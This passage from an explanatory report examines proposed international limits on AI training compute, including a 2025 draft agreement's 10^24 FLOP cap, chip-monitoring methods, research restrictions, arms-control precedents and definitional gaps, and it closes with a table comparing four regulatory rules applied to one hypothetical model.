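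The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the agency considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. It defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, so giving a model tasks and recording its answers does not count as training. Evaluators would need the exception only if they had to train the model to test it, for instance by fine-tuning it to see whether someone could remove its safeguards. The Technical Body could also evaluate models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to revise the thresholds.

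To enforce these limits, governments would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, using a fast low-precision format, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They chose 16 as a matter of judgment. According to a note to *Article II* on the book's website, it is twice the limit the book described as clearly safe.

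Companies could keep running existing models on the declared chips. Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, describes how inspectors could permit this while blocking large training runs, by limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, while groups of chips that only answer users' questions hardly need to communicate with each other. Scher (2025) warns in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that better methods of distributed training might defeat this limit.

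### Limits on research

A fixed cap would restrict less each year if researchers kept finding better training methods. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match the imagined model with 70 billion parameters, which took 6.3 × 10^24, after about 20 months:

log(6.3) / log(3) ≈ 1.7 years

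A single discovery can have a similar effect. According to the same research, the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

The draft offers two remedies. The head of the Technical Body could change a threshold immediately in an urgent case, though the change would lapse after 30 days without American and Chinese approval. The draft would also restrict research on training methods that greatly improve general-purpose models or greatly reduce the computation they need, on ways to train outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which projects to forbid and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

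*Article VIII* on the book's website goes further, restricting any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make them more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use. It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

The drafters cite an American law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as a precedent because nuclear test bans do not restrict research to this extent. The act made information about manufacturing atomic weapons secret by default. The drafters suggest that governments could enforce the AI restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Scher still calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

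The permission to keep running existing models may now be a larger weakness. Scher said in August 2025 that it suited a world in which, to his knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. Under the draft, once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models. If the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is close to that level of automation, the agreement would now need rules on inference that the 2025 text lacks. The ban on some research would still cover work that people assigned to AI agents, but inspectors would have to find out what the agents were doing.

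### Test bans and arsenal ceilings as precedents

The drafters cite precedents to show that governments have agreed to comparable measures before, and they caution that this does not prove the measures would work for AI. Scher used precedents the same way in his talk, citing cuts in nuclear arsenals, limits on testing, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals. The drafters can therefore cite a test ban as a precedent without holding that a training run is a kind of test.

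The draft's main test-ban precedent for its training cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty appears in a footnote. The 1974 treaty shows that governments can agree on a numerical limit, which avoids some of the disputes that vaguer language causes. The drafters also see a similar purpose, since they believe the 150-kiloton limit somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads and a FLOP limit would hinder that of more capable models.

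American designers got the W88 warhead into service despite the 1974 limit by testing it at reduced yield. An AI developer could likewise train a small model and predict how well a large one would perform. But it could not deploy the large model without training it, because training produces the weights.

The drafters cite the Washington Naval Treaty and START because both set ceilings below what countries already had. START required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The training cap is also below the size of the leading 2025 models, but the draft does not require anyone to delete a model. In this respect it is more like a test ban than like those two treaties.

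For new models, the closest match is another part of the Washington treaty, which limited the size of individual warships. Countries could not build a battleship of more than 35,000 tons, even if they kept it in port. A cap on the size of a training run similarly limits what developers can make. The treaty also limited each navy's total tonnage. The draft limits how many copies of a permitted model a company may run only through its controls on chips, which are closer to an arsenal ceiling. Governments would have to register their large chip clusters, and the coalition could limit how many AI chips the world's factories made each year.

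The limit on post-training resembles a rule in SALT II that let each side modernize its existing missiles within a margin of five percent. Both rules allow what already exists but restrict how far its owner may improve it.

### Declaring large runs without capping them

Daley examines a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other side monitor it. An undeclared run above that size would be a violation, but declared runs could be any size. The purpose is to reduce strategic surprise by letting each country know when the other has started a major run, while both remain free to develop AI.

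Daley does not claim that the two governments are ready for such an agreement. The agreement would make sense only if both expected development to continue and neither expected a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A country that believed it was about to gain such a monopoly would have little reason to warn its rival.

Large runs suit this kind of agreement because they can leave evidence before the model is complete. Under Daley's scheme, companies would keep hard-to-falsify records of chip use, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories. If the two did not match, the secretariat could ask for access to the site. Daley wants monitoring to take place during the run, because a system that finds a violation only after someone has trained and copied the model gives no warning.

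A violator with enough chips might finish pretraining a model before inspectors had arrived and understood what they were looking at. Pretraining the imagined model would take about 15 days on 10,000 H100 chips, but only a day and a half on 100,000 if there were no loss of efficiency. Under the 2025 draft, a country would have up to 24 hours to admit inspectors after the United States and China had both agreed to a special inspection.

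Continuous monitoring might also expose secrets, because a series of innocuous reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. Daley fears a cycle in which governments withhold data to protect these secrets, the missing data leave more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. To slow the cycle, Daley proposes "filterability," which means separating information about compliance from everything else the monitoring could reveal. The inspected country could also check what the inspectors had collected. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible against a hostile state.

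Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could let China and the United States cooperate more on AI risks that cross borders. A declaration rule would be a natural first step, because neither country would have to give up a planned model.

### What counts as a training run

A cap and a declaration rule both depend on what counts as one training run. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) describe definitions and mechanics as "really annoying (and critical)." They explain that verification between states means determining whether a country's observed behavior is consistent with the restrictions it accepted. Inspectors cannot do this if the parties have not agreed on which behavior the restrictions cover.

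A recent nuclear proposal shows why such choices matter. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The pledge would need a list of the systems it counts, and China's empty missile silos and H-6N bomber don't fit neatly into the old American and Russian categories. Because the limit would cover launchers, not warheads, China could also keep moving toward parity in warheads without breaking it.

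The 2025 draft is more explicit about training than the CTBT is about nuclear explosions. It counts as training any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. It also specifies how to count operations, so a developer could not lower its total by using less precise arithmetic.

The American zero-yield reading of the CTBT is based on the physical difference between a chain reaction that grows and one that dies out, even if outsiders struggle to observe it. No definition of a training run can match that advantage. The 10^24 FLOP threshold is a choice, as 150 kilotons was, and a run slightly above it produces much the same model as a run slightly below.

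Adding up computation is harder than adding up explosions was. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had a rule for deciding when several explosions were one test, based on their timing and the distance between them. A developer can stop training, save the weights and resume months later. Neither the draft's definition of a training run nor its article on training explains whether to add such sessions together. Suppose a company wanted to give an existing model 5 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training. A single run of that size would be five times the limit. If the company divided the training into 50 runs of 10^22 FLOP and inspectors counted each run separately, none would need approval. Inspectors could object that the company was evading the thresholds, but a rule that added up all the training a model had received would be clearer.

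The draft's line between pretraining and post-training is fairly easy to apply. All the training that Cursor added to Kimi K2.5 would count as post-training, including the further pretraining on code, because it came after the model's original pretraining. But some AI systems do not fit neatly into the modern sequence of pretraining, post-training and inference. The drafters give the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that was state of the art in 2016.

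Some ways of improving a model fall outside the definition. Better prompts, longer reasoning and most scaffolding are not training because they do not change the parameters. The definition is also unclear about computation that produces data for a later run. The European Commission counts the generation of private synthetic data toward a model's total, but the draft does not mention it. A developer could therefore claim that a large amount of computation spent creating training examples was ordinary inference.

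### One model under four rules

The imagined model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, illustrates how these rules differ. Its pretraining takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then adds 5 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training, evaluates the model, uses it for AI research and releases it. The comparison assumes that each rule takes effect before the developer starts. Daley does not specify a threshold for the declaration rule, so the comparison assumes that it applies above 10^24 FLOP.

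| Step | 2025 draft | Declare and monitor | 60-day wait before use in AI research | Release license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Forbidden | Allowed if declared and monitored | Untouched | Untouched |
| Post-training | Forbidden | Allowed, but may need declaring | Untouched | Untouched |
| Capability evaluation | No model to evaluate | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Internal use for AI research | No model to use | Untouched | Delayed by 60 days | Untouched |
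| Release | No model to release | Untouched | Untouched | Delayed or forbidden |
| What the rule limits | Development | None of these steps, if the developer complies | Fielding inside the company | Fielding outside the company |

**The 2025 draft** limits development. Pretraining would use more than six times the compute the cap allows, so the developer would have to plan a smaller training run. By the formula for training compute, it could train a model with about 11 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens, or keep all 70 billion parameters and use only about 2.4 trillion tokens. Either run would still need American and Chinese approval. The draft also limits proving, but only because it prevents the original model from being built, so the developer would never find out how well that design worked at full size.

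If the developer had finished pretraining before the agreement took effect, it could keep, evaluate, use and release the base model. The draft would still limit further development. The planned post-training would be five times the limit, so the developer could do at most a fifth of it in one approved run.

**The declaration rule** would not stop any of these steps, so it would not limit development, proving or fielding. The developer would declare the pretraining run and accept monitoring, which might delay the start. Post-training on its own is below 10^24 FLOP and would need a declaration only if the rule counted it together with pretraining. The rival government would learn that a large run was under way, but not necessarily what the model could do. This warning might lead it to speed up its own program or prepare its defenses.

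The 60-day waiting period is the shortest that Amodei proposes for the law. If pretraining and post-training took 16 days, the company could release the model as soon as training ended, but could not use it to improve its successors until day 76. The rule limits one kind of fielding to slow the development of later models. In practice, it would probably not apply to this model, because it covers only models that significantly advance the frontier, and dozens of larger models exist.

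**A release license** would limit only fielding outside the company, by requiring the government's permission before the public could use the model. The American framework of June 2026 is formally voluntary, but a binding version might give officials the same 30 days to decide, which would make day 46 the earliest release date. Until then, the developer's staff could use the model for any purpose, including work on its successor. If the government refused permission, they could continue indefinitely.
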